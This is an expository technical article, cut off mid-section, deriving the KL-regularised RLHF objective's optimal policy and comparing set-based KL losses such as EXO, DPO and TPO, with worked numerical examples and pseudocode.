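# Matching a language model's output distribution to reward-model scores: KL losses over sampled responses

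## The RLHF objective and the distribution it aims at

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from those comparisons to score responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Since 2023, researchers have published methods that keep the scores but replace the reinforcement learning step. These methods sample several responses to a prompt and turn their scores into a probability distribution over those responses. They then train the language model to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between that distribution and the model's own probabilities over the same responses.

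The standard RLHF objective has an exact solution, which is a probability distribution with a simple formula in terms of the reward scores. This is the reason to match a model's probabilities to the scores, even though the two are different kinds of number.

### From human comparisons to a reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response $y$ gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, so we can treat the model as a distribution over complete responses. Drawing a response from the model and computing the probability of a given response both take little compute. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a distribution over actions, and here the actions are whole responses. The symbol $\pi_\theta$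 stands for the policy in training, with parameters $\theta$.

RLHF usually has three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations labellers wrote, using about 13,000 prompts. In the second stage, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and OpenAI trained a *reward model* on those pairs. The third stage needed no human labels. OpenAI used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) to train the fine-tuned model against the reward model's scores on 31,000 further prompts. A frozen copy of the model from the first stage serves as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

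The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. Fitting it to comparisons requires an assumption about how scores give rise to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\Pr(\text{a person prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2)=\sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Each response wins with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, and the difference $\Delta$ between the two scores is the log odds that a person picks the first response. The first response wins 50% of the time if the scores are equal, 73% if it leads by 1, and 88% if it leads by 2. Training minimises the loss $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points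 higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower.

The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so the data cannot determine a constant added to all of them. Ouyang and colleagues shift the scores so that those of the labellers' demonstrations have a mean of zero. In cross-validation, their reward models correctly predicted only about 72% of the choices made by labellers whose data was used in training, and about 70% of those made by other labellers.

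### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average of the log-ratio $\log p/q$ under $p$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the value because the average is then taken under $q$. For a policy $\pi$ meant to approximate a target $\pi^*$, the *reverse KL* is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ and the *forward KL* is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$.

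Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The target gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.99 and 0.01. With natural logarithms,

$$\text{reverse: } 0.99\log\tfrac{0.99}{0.5}+0.01\log\tfrac{0.01}{0.5}\approx 0.64, \qquad \text{forward: } 0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.01}\approx 1.61.$$

If the policy gives the second response zero probability, the reverse KL rises only to $\log 2\approx 0.69$, while the forward KL becomes infinite. If the policy instead stays at 0.99 and 0.01 and the target changes to 1 and 0, the forward KL is only about 0.01, but the reverse KL is infinite because the policy gives some probability to a response that has none under the target. Roughly, the reverse KL penalizes producing a bad response more than missing a good one, and the forward KL does the opposite.

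### The objective and its exact solution

In the third stage of RLHF the policy should earn a high reward without moving far from the reference policy:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The *temperature* $\beta>0$ sets the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it trained on, and without a penalty the policy would lose its diversity. In practice one subtracts $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward and hands the result to PPO. (Real training runs follow the formula only approximately. The main InstructGPT models, for example, had an extra term that rewarded them for still predicting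 ordinary pretraining text.)

The solution takes a few lines of algebra, which follow the appendix of Rafailov and colleagues. Fix one prompt and let $J(\pi)$ be the quantity in the large brackets. The KL term is itself an average under $\pi$, so the two terms merge:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

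$$-\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big].$$

Since $r/\beta=\log\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$-\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\Big].$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not add up to one. They add up to the *normalising constant*

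$$Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution, the *reward-tilted distribution*:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Now put $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)$ in place of the denominator. The term $\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response, so it comes out of the average:

$$-\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x), \qquad\text{or}\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

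The term $\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reference policy, the reward and $\beta$, but not on $\pi$, so it shifts $J$ by the same amount for every policy and does not affect the gradient. Maximising the RLHF objective is therefore equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to $\pi^*$. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues stated the solution $\pi^*$ in 2019 without a derivation. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022) proved its connection to the reverse KL in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*.

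For example, suppose the reference policy gives two responses probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta=1$. Then $Z=0.8+0.2e\approx1.34$, and the target probabilities are about 0.60 and 0.40. The reference policy scores $J=0.20$. A policy that always gives the better response scores $1-\log 5\approx-0.61$, because the penalty exceeds the reward. The target achieves the maximum score, $\log Z\approx0.30$. With the same rewards and $\beta=0.1$, the target probability of the second response is above 99.9%.

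Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the identity also holds for any restricted family of policies. If a neural network cannot represent $\pi^*$ exactly, the RLHF objective is highest at the member of its family with the smallest reverse KL to $\pi^*$. The result requires a reward with an upper bound, which keeps $Z(x)$ finite, and a reference policy that gives every response some probability. The divergence is a reverse KL because the penalty is one. If the penalty is written with the reference policy first, the target changes and the gradient is not that of a forward KL to the new target, according to GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

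### The target as a Bayesian posterior

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret it that way in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference policy is the prior, which describes which responses are plausible before considering whether they are good. The factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

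To make this exact they introduce a binary variable $O$, with $O=1$ meaning that the output meets the standard, and set $p(O=1\mid y)=\exp r(y)$ with $\beta=1$. If $r(y)$ is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, for instance, the posterior is the reference policy's distribution over texts, conditioned on their being inoffensive. The overall probability of success is then $p(O=1)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp r(y)$, which is $Z$, and Jensen's inequality gives

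$$\log p(O=1)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The right-hand side is the RLHF objective. By the identity above, the gap between the two sides is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Maximizing the objective over $\pi$ to close this gap is a form of variational inference, which approximates an intractable posterior with the closest tractable distribution.

The construction requires $r\le0$ so that $\exp r$ does not exceed one. A bounded reward can be shifted to satisfy this, because subtracting a constant leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged. A more serious concern is that the exponential of a learned score may not be the probability of anything. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the term "pseudo-likelihood", and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the likelihood step as informal. The derivation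 of $\pi^*$ does not depend on interpreting $\exp r$ as a probability.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley use the Bayesian reading to separate modelling, which means choosing the target distribution, from inference, which means getting a model to approximate it. A trained policy can perform poorly because the target was wrong or because training did not get close to it, and the remedies differ. The losses over sampled responses mostly keep the RLHF target and change the inference method. Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that their view gives little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$. Whether to aim for a distribution or for the single best answer is a separate question.

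### Without the KL term

With $\beta=0$ only the expected reward remains. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so if a single response has the highest reward, the optimal policy gives that response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley stress that this would happen even with a perfect search and a perfect reward model. If several responses tie for the highest reward, every distribution over them is optimal. Ties are normal when the reward comes from a checker that marks answers right or wrong. Any positive $\beta$ makes the optimal policy unique, and Dymetman shows that for such a reward, as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, $\pi^*$ approaches the reference policy conditioned on a correct answer, which preserves the relative frequencies of the correct answers.

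A small $\beta$ brings much of the collapse back, though. For any two responses the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\Big).$$

GX-Chen and colleagues use $\beta=0.001$ as an example of weak regularisation. At that value, a reward gap of 0.01 between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by about 22,000. They conclude that a policy can lose diversity by matching its target correctly.

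Optimizing the RLHF objective can produce a policy less diverse than the target. Dymetman gives a toy case with five responses, three of them correct. One policy covers the correct responses in the right proportions and is correct 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single correct response and is correct 98% of the time. The first is much closer to the ideal, yet the second has the higher objective value for $\beta$ below about 0.06 (a threshold that follows from his figures). A network that cannot reach $\pi^*$ may therefore concentrate on a few safe answers. Some researchers nevertheless drop the KL penalty when training models for long chains of reasoning, because they think it restricts the policy too much.

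### The sum over all possible texts

$\pi^*$ is hard to use directly because computing the probability it assigns to even one response requires $Z(x)$, a sum over texts of every length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ different texts of exactly 100 tokens. One can estimate $Z(x)$ by averaging $\exp(r/\beta)$ over responses sampled from the reference policy, but Rafailov and colleagues say this takes a lot of computation, and when $\beta$ is small, a few rare, high-scoring responses dominate the average.

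Sampling from $\pi^*$ is no easier. In principle, one could draw responses from the reference policy and keep each with probability $\exp((r-r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. But at $\beta=0.1$, a response 2 points below the maximum would be kept about twice in a billion draws. This rules out the simplest way of minimising the forward KL, which requires samples from the target, as *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes. The reverse KL requires samples from the policy itself, but ordinary gradients cannot pass through the sampling of discrete tokens, which is why RLHF uses reinforcement learning.

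The ratio of two target probabilities can be computed because $Z(x)$ cancels from it. DPO, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses this cancellation for pairs of responses. With $K$ responses, the ratios determine each response's share of the set's total target probability, and a sum of $K$ terms replaces the sum over all texts. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024), which introduced the method EXO, rewrites the reverse KL as an average over responses from the supervised fine-tuned model and then compares two distributions over $K$ samples.

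## How the loss is built from a set of sampled responses

EXO starts from the reverse KL between the policy and the reward-tilted distribution $\pi^*$. Importance sampling turns this average over the policy's own responses into one over the reference policy's, by multiplying each term by the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right].$$

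The parameters $\theta$ now appear only inside the brackets, so the loss can be minimised with ordinary gradients. The remaining obstacle is the normalising constant $Z(x)$ in $\pi^*$. The method in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* removes it by drawing several responses and normalising over that set.

### The two distributions over the set

For each prompt $x$, EXO draws $K$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_K$ independently from the reference policy, and a reward model scores them. Write $r_i$ for the score of $y_i$. A softmax, which exponentiates a list of numbers and divides each result by the total, turns the scores into the reward's set distribution:

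$$w_i=\frac{\exp(r_i/\beta)}{\sum_{j=1}^K\exp(r_j/\beta)}.$$

The policy's set distribution is also a softmax, but its inputs are log-ratios between the policy and the reference policy:

$$P_{\theta,i}=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^K\exp(s_j)},\qquad s_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

The loss is the KL divergence between these two lists of $K$ numbers, averaged over sets and prompts:

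$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_K\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^K P_{\theta,i}\log\frac{P_{\theta,i}}{w_i}\right].$$

This is a reverse KL, since the policy's distribution does the averaging. Swapping $P_\theta$ and $w$ gives the forward KL.

$P_{\theta,i}$ measures how much training has raised the probability of $y_i$ compared with the rest of the set, not how likely the policy is to produce $y_i$. If training doubles the probability of $y_i$ and leaves the probabilities of the other $K-1$ responses unchanged, $P_{\theta,i}$ is $2/(K+1)$, whether $y_i$ was common or rare before training.

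### A worked example

Take three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1, and a policy that still equals the reference policy. The exponentials of the rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and they add up to 11.11, so

$$w\approx(0.665,\ 0.245,\ 0.090).$$

All three log-ratios are zero, so $P_\theta=(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. The two divergences are

$$\text{reverse: }\ \tfrac13\sum_i\log\frac{1/3}{w_i}\approx0.309,\qquad\text{forward: }\ \sum_i w_i\log\frac{w_i}{1/3}\approx0.266.$$

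Both reach zero when the log-ratios of the three responses are 1 apart. Suppose the reference policy gives the responses log-probabilities of −110, −100 and −105. The best response starts 10 below the second and must end 9 below it. The second starts 5 above the third and must end 6 above it. The best response therefore remains much rarer than the second even after perfect training. This matches $\pi^*$, where at $\beta=1$ a reward lead of 1 adds 1 to the difference in log-probability and the reference policy determines the rest.

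### What cancels, and why $w$ leaves out the reference policy

Dividing the formula for $\pi^*$ by the reference policy gives $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}=\exp(r/\beta)/Z(x)$. Normalising this ratio over the set removes $Z(x)$, which appears once in the numerator and once in every term of the denominator:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_i\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}{\sum_j\pi^*(y_j\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x)}=\frac{\exp(r_i/\beta)/Z(x)}{\sum_j\exp(r_j/\beta)/Z(x)}=w_i.$$

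Any constant $c(x)$ added to all the rewards for a prompt cancels in the same way, since it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$. The loss therefore does not depend on this constant, which comparison data cannot determine. A reward error that differs between responses, such as a bonus for length, does not cancel.

The algebra also explains where the reference policy went. Both set distributions divide a model's probability by the probability with which the responses were sampled. For the policy this gives $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the log-ratio. For the target, the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ inside $\pi^*$ cancels against the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the denominator, and only the reward is left. If another sampling policy $\mu$ had produced the responses, the cancellation would be incomplete:

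$$P_{\theta,i}\propto\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\mu(y_i\mid x)},\qquad w_i\propto\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}{\mu(y_i\mid x)}\exp(r_i/\beta).$$

*Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of this type, but with the policy just before the update in place of the reference policy. The scores inside the softmax are $r_i/\beta$ plus the log-ratio of that earlier policy to the sampling policy. When the responses are sampled from the earlier policy, the log-ratio is zero and the target is again $\mathrm{softmax}(r/\beta)$.

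*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) supports the same rule for weighted supervised fine-tuning, a simpler loss that raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to a weight. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a checker rather than a reward model supplies the score.) According to the paper, the target of this training is the sampling policy multiplied by the weight. With samples from the reference policy, training leads to $\pi^*$ only if the weight is $\exp(r/\beta)$ times a factor that depends on the prompt alone. Multiplying $w$ by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to bring the prior back in would change the target to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^2\exp(r/\beta)$.

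Weighted fine-tuning skips $P_\theta$ and minimises $-\sum_i w_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$. It also has the right target, but performance dropped severely when Qu and colleagues tried it on mathematics problems with the small open model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, keeping their target unchanged. They attribute the drop to the lack of competition between responses. The weights are all positive, so each step pushes up the probability of every sampled response, including the bad ones, whereas a loss on $P_\theta$ can only raise one response's share by lowering others.

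### What zero loss means

If the loss is zero for every set the reference policy could produce, then $s_i-r_i/\beta$ takes the same value for all responses to a prompt, because any two of them can occur in the same set. The policy's probabilities must add up to one, which fixes that value at $-\log Z(x)$, so the policy equals $\pi^*$. This holds for any $K \ge 2$.

A real policy is not at zero loss, and then the size of the set matters. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* proves that the set loss has the same gradient as the full reverse KL in the limit of infinitely many responses. The proof concerns the two denominators. Under the reference policy the average of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is 1 and the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ is $Z(x)$, so for large $K$ the two sums approach $K$ and $K\,Z(x)$. Substituting these values gives

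$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)\to\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_K\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_i\mid x)}\right],$$

which is the importance-sampling formula for the reverse KL. With the 4 or 8 responses that EXO uses in its experiments, the sums fluctuate from set to set and the equality is only approximate.

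### Splitting the temperature in two

EXO's full version has two temperature settings. One multiplies the log-ratios and the other divides the rewards:

$$P_\theta=\mathrm{softmax}(\beta_\pi s),\qquad w=\mathrm{softmax}(r/\beta_r),\qquad \beta_\pi\beta_r=\beta.$$

The two distributions agree when $\beta_\pi(s_i-s_j)=(r_i-r_j)/\beta_r$ for every pair, or equivalently $s_i-s_j=(r_i-r_j)/\beta$. Only the product $\beta=\beta_\pi\beta_r$ affects the ideal policy, which is still $\pi^*$ at temperature $\beta$. In terms of full distributions, the loss now compares a blend proportional to $\pi_\theta^{\beta_\pi}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\beta_\pi}$, rather than $\pi_\theta$ itself, with the reward-tilted distribution at temperature $\beta_r$. The blend's normalising constant changes during training, but it is the same for every response in the set, so it cancels as well.

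At one end of the range, $\beta_\pi=1$ and $\beta_r=\beta$, so the whole temperature acts on the reward, as in the RLHF objective that PPO optimises. At the other end, $\beta_r=1$ and $\beta_\pi=\beta$, so it acts on the log-ratios, as in DPO. With two responses, $w$ is then the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers each one, and the policy's share for the first response is $\sigma(\beta(s_1-s_2))$, the expression inside DPO's loss.

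The split does change the loss when the policy is not at the optimum. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 again and $\beta=0.05$, every split requires log-ratio gaps of 20 between successive responses. At $\beta_r=1$ the target is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). At $\beta_r=0.05$ the second response gets a target share of about two in a billion, so $w$ puts nearly all its weight on the best response. A forward KL to this target is almost zero once the policy does the same, and it then barely depends on how the policy divides the remaining share between the other two responses.

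For summarisation, dialogue and instruction following, the EXO experiments used $\beta_\pi=0.5$, $\beta_r=0.1$ and $K=4$. On the dialogue task there was also a comparison of four splits with the product fixed at 0.05, in which GPT-4 judged the trained model's replies against the preferred replies in the dataset:

| $\beta_\pi$ | $\beta_r$ | Win rate, GPT-4 | Win rate, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
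| 0.05 (as in DPO) | 1 | 57.5% | 88.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 59.5% | 88.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 60.0% | 87.2% |
| 1 (as in PPO) | 0.05 | 52.0% | 84.8% |

Each GPT-4 win rate is based on only 100 prompts, so its standard error is about 5 percentage points and the advantage of the middle settings could be chance. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* recommends a moderate $\beta_\pi$ with a low $\beta_r$, such as 0.5 and 0.1, based on a separate experiment on the same task that varied one coefficient at a time without holding their product fixed. In that experiment, the GPT-4 win rate began to fall once $\beta_\pi$ dropped below 0.5.

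EXO can also work without a reward model when the data consist of human choices between two responses. It then sets $K=2$ and fixes $w$ at $1-\varepsilon$ for the preferred response and $\varepsilon$ for the other, with $\varepsilon=0.001$, because a target of exactly 1 and 0 would make the reverse KL infinite. Choosing $\varepsilon$ is equivalent to choosing a reward gap. Here the target log odds are log 999, or about 6.9. To match them, the log-ratios of the two responses must differ by 13.8 at $\beta_\pi=0.5$ and by 69 at $\beta_\pi=0.1$, the value in EXO's sentiment task.

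### The loss in code

In pseudocode, one training step with a reward model looks like this:

```
for each prompt x in the batch:
    y[1..K] = K samples from pi_ref given x
    r[i]    = reward_model(x, y[i])
    s[i]    = logprob(pi_theta, y[i] | x) - logprob(pi_ref, y[i] | x)
    log_P   = log_softmax(beta_pi * s)
    log_w   = log_softmax(r / beta_r)
    loss_x  = sum_i exp(log_P[i]) * (log_P[i] - log_w[i])     # reverse KL
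    # forward KL instead: sum_i exp(log_w[i]) * (log_w[i] - log_P[i])
update theta to reduce the average of loss_x
```

Only `logprob(pi_theta, ...)` depends on the parameters. Since the reference policy is frozen, one can generate and score all responses before training and store the reference log-probabilities with them. The log-probabilities must describe the distribution that produced the samples. For example, most of the EXO experiments divide the model's token scores by 0.8 during both training and generation.

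A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, but Qu and colleagues define it as their average. When all responses have the same length $L$, this is equivalent to setting $\beta_\pi=1/L$. When lengths differ, the effective $\beta_\pi$ varies within a single set. Changing a 500-token response's share by a given amount then requires five times as large a change in total log-probability as it would for a 100-token response. As a result, the loss is no longer minimized exactly at $\pi^*$.

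### Normalising raw probabilities instead of log-ratios

Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, puts the sampling model in a different place. In this method, TPO, a frozen copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, draws $K$ responses. TPO then standardises their scores within the set, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation to get $u_i$. If all scores are equal, every $u_i$ is zero. Without this step, scores of 100, 0 and −100 would give an almost deterministic target, while 1, 0 and −1, which express the same ranking, would give a mild one. The two distributions over the set are

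$$p_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\sum_j\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)},\qquad q_i=\frac{p_i^{\text{old}}\exp(u_i)}{\sum_j p_j^{\text{old}}\exp(u_j)},$$

where $p^{\text{old}}$ is the same quantity as $p$ but computed with $\pi_{\text{old}}$. (A temperature can divide $u_i$, but Kaddour leaves it at 1.) Training minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i\log p_i$, which has the same gradient as the forward KL from $q$ to $p$. The factor $p^{\text{old}}$ is the *anchor*, which ties the target to the model that drew the samples. Leaving it out gives an unanchored loss, which compares raw policy probabilities with a softmax of the scores alone.

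The comparison of these normalisations that follows is a derivation from the formulas, not a result that either paper reports. Let $\ell_i$ be the log-probability of $y_i$ under the policy and $a_i$ its log-probability under the model that drew the samples, and let $r_i/\beta$ stand for the scores in all cases. Two softmaxes are equal exactly when their inputs differ by a constant $c$, so the loss is zero under these conditions:

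$$\begin{aligned}\text{EXO:}\quad & \ell_i-a_i=r_i/\beta+c\\ \text{TPO:}\quad & \ell_i=a_i+r_i/\beta+c\\ \text{unanchored:}\quad & \ell_i=r_i/\beta+c\end{aligned}$$

EXO and TPO impose the same condition, with $a_i$ on different sides of the equation. Across the set, the policy must be proportional to the sampling model multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The unanchored loss requires the policy to be proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$ alone. This difference is easy to miss in code because EXO and the unanchored loss use the same target, $\mathrm{softmax}(r/\beta)$, and differ only in that EXO subtracts the sampling model's log-probability on the policy's side.

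EXO anchors to a fixed reference policy, though, while TPO anchors to a new copy of the policy in every round. Qu and colleagues show that repeating such an update exactly $t$ times, at temperature $\tau$, multiplies the starting policy by $\exp(t\,r/\tau)$. In the notation of the RLHF objective, the result is $\pi^*$ with $\beta=\tau/t$, so the target sharpens with every round and the policy approaches one that only gives responses with the highest reward.

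### Counting the sampling probability twice

Although EXO and TPO agree on where the loss is zero, they weight the responses differently on the way there. A set drawn from a model already reflects that model's probabilities, because likely responses turn up more often. EXO therefore gives the sampled responses equal starting weights. TPO also multiplies each response by its own probability, and in a large set the total weight near a response $y$ is then proportional to

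$$\underbrace{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}_{\text{how often it appears}}\times\underbrace{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\exp(u)}_{\text{weight per appearance}}=\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)^2\exp(u).$$

Kaddour's own characterisation of the target leads to the same conclusion. The distribution $q$ maximises the expected score over the set minus a KL penalty for moving away from $p^{\text{old}}$. The target $\mathrm{softmax}(r/\beta)$ maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times a KL penalty for moving away from the uniform distribution over the set. For independent samples, the uniform distribution represents the model they came from. If the set instead lists every possible action once, as in Kaddour's small exact test problems, it does not already reflect the model's probabilities, so $p^{\text{old}}$ is the right starting point.

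For whole responses the effect can be large. Go back to the three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0 and log-probabilities of −110, −100 and −105, and leave the rewards unstandardised so that only the normalisation differs:

| Loss | Policy's starting distribution | Target | Forward KL at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXO's distributions | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | 0.27 |
| TPO | (0.00005, 0.993, 0.007) | (0.0001, 0.997, 0.002) | 0.002 |
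| Unanchored | (0.00005, 0.993, 0.007) | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | 6.3 |

In the TPO row, the second response takes almost all the weight in both distributions because its probability is $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ times that of the best response. Gradient descent on a forward KL raises each response's log-probability in proportion to its target share minus its current share. For the best response, this difference is 0.33 with EXO's distributions and 0.00008 with TPO's, about 4,000 times smaller. The optimum is unchanged, but this set of responses provides almost no gradient toward it.

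Gaps of 10 in log-probability are not unusual. If each token's log-probability had a standard deviation of 1 and tokens were independent, the totals for 100-token responses would have a standard deviation of 10, and differences in length would add to it. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens, as Qu and colleagues do, would shrink a gap of 10 between two 100-token responses to 0.1. Kaddour uses the sum and still trained models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters successfully with TPO, so the double weighting does not prevent learning. But it makes the loss depend on a few likely responses in each set, which matters most when the good responses are rare.

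### Leaving out the anchor

The unanchored loss has the opposite problem. In the example, it starts at more than twenty times the value of the loss with EXO's distributions, mostly because training would have to undo differences in the probabilities the reference policy assigns to the responses. The second response has a higher reward than the third, yet the unanchored loss shrinks its lead in log-probability from 5 to 1. More generally, two responses with equal rewards must end up equally probable, even if one is a single sentence and the other is three pages long. The target then reflects how plausible a text is only to the extent that the reward model scores it.

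Kaddour tested the effect of the anchor on a synthetic task. A small transformer, trained from scratch, had to output ten tokens from a vocabulary of two and received a reward only if the entire sequence was correct. Each set contained eight responses, and the experiment ran with 20 random seeds. TPO ended with errors in 7.4% of sequences, compared with more than 99% when the anchor was removed.

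The sets in which every response fails probably account for much of this. There are 1,024 possible sequences, so an untrained model produces no correct answer in about 99% of its sets of eight, and all the standardised scores in those sets are zero. With the anchor, the target equals the old probabilities and the first gradient step on the set is zero. Without it, the target is uniform, and training pushes the model towards giving eight wrong sequences equal probability. These repeated updates towards randomness work against the updates from the rare sets that contain a correct answer.

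The 99% figure does not show how much the anchor matters relative to other parts of the method, because two other variants also exceeded 99% at this length. One kept TPO's responses and standardised scores but used an ordinary policy-gradient update. The other removed the KL penalty from GRPO, another reinforcement learning method that compares responses within a set. GRPO with the penalty ended at 50.4%. The task also starts from an untrained network, so the anchor protects only what the model has learned so far in the same run, which is far less than a pretrained language model could lose.

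## Forward and reverse KL over the sampled set

The forward and reverse KL between $P_\theta$ and $w$ are both zero exactly when the two distributions agree. Minimising either one therefore leads to the same policy, given a flexible enough policy, consistent targets and enough training. EXO minimises the reverse KL, and DPO minimises a special case of the forward KL. The two directions weight the sampled responses differently during training, and they lead to different policies if the labels are noisy or the policy cannot represent its target.

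### The two gradients

The reference policy is frozen, so the gradient of the log-ratio $s_k$ is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)$. The gradient of either loss is a weighted sum of these $K$ vectors. The weights follow from the derivative of the softmax,

$$\frac{\partial \log P_{\theta,i}}{\partial s_k}=\mathbb{1}[i=k]-P_{\theta,k},$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i=k]$ is 1 if $i=k$ and 0 otherwise.

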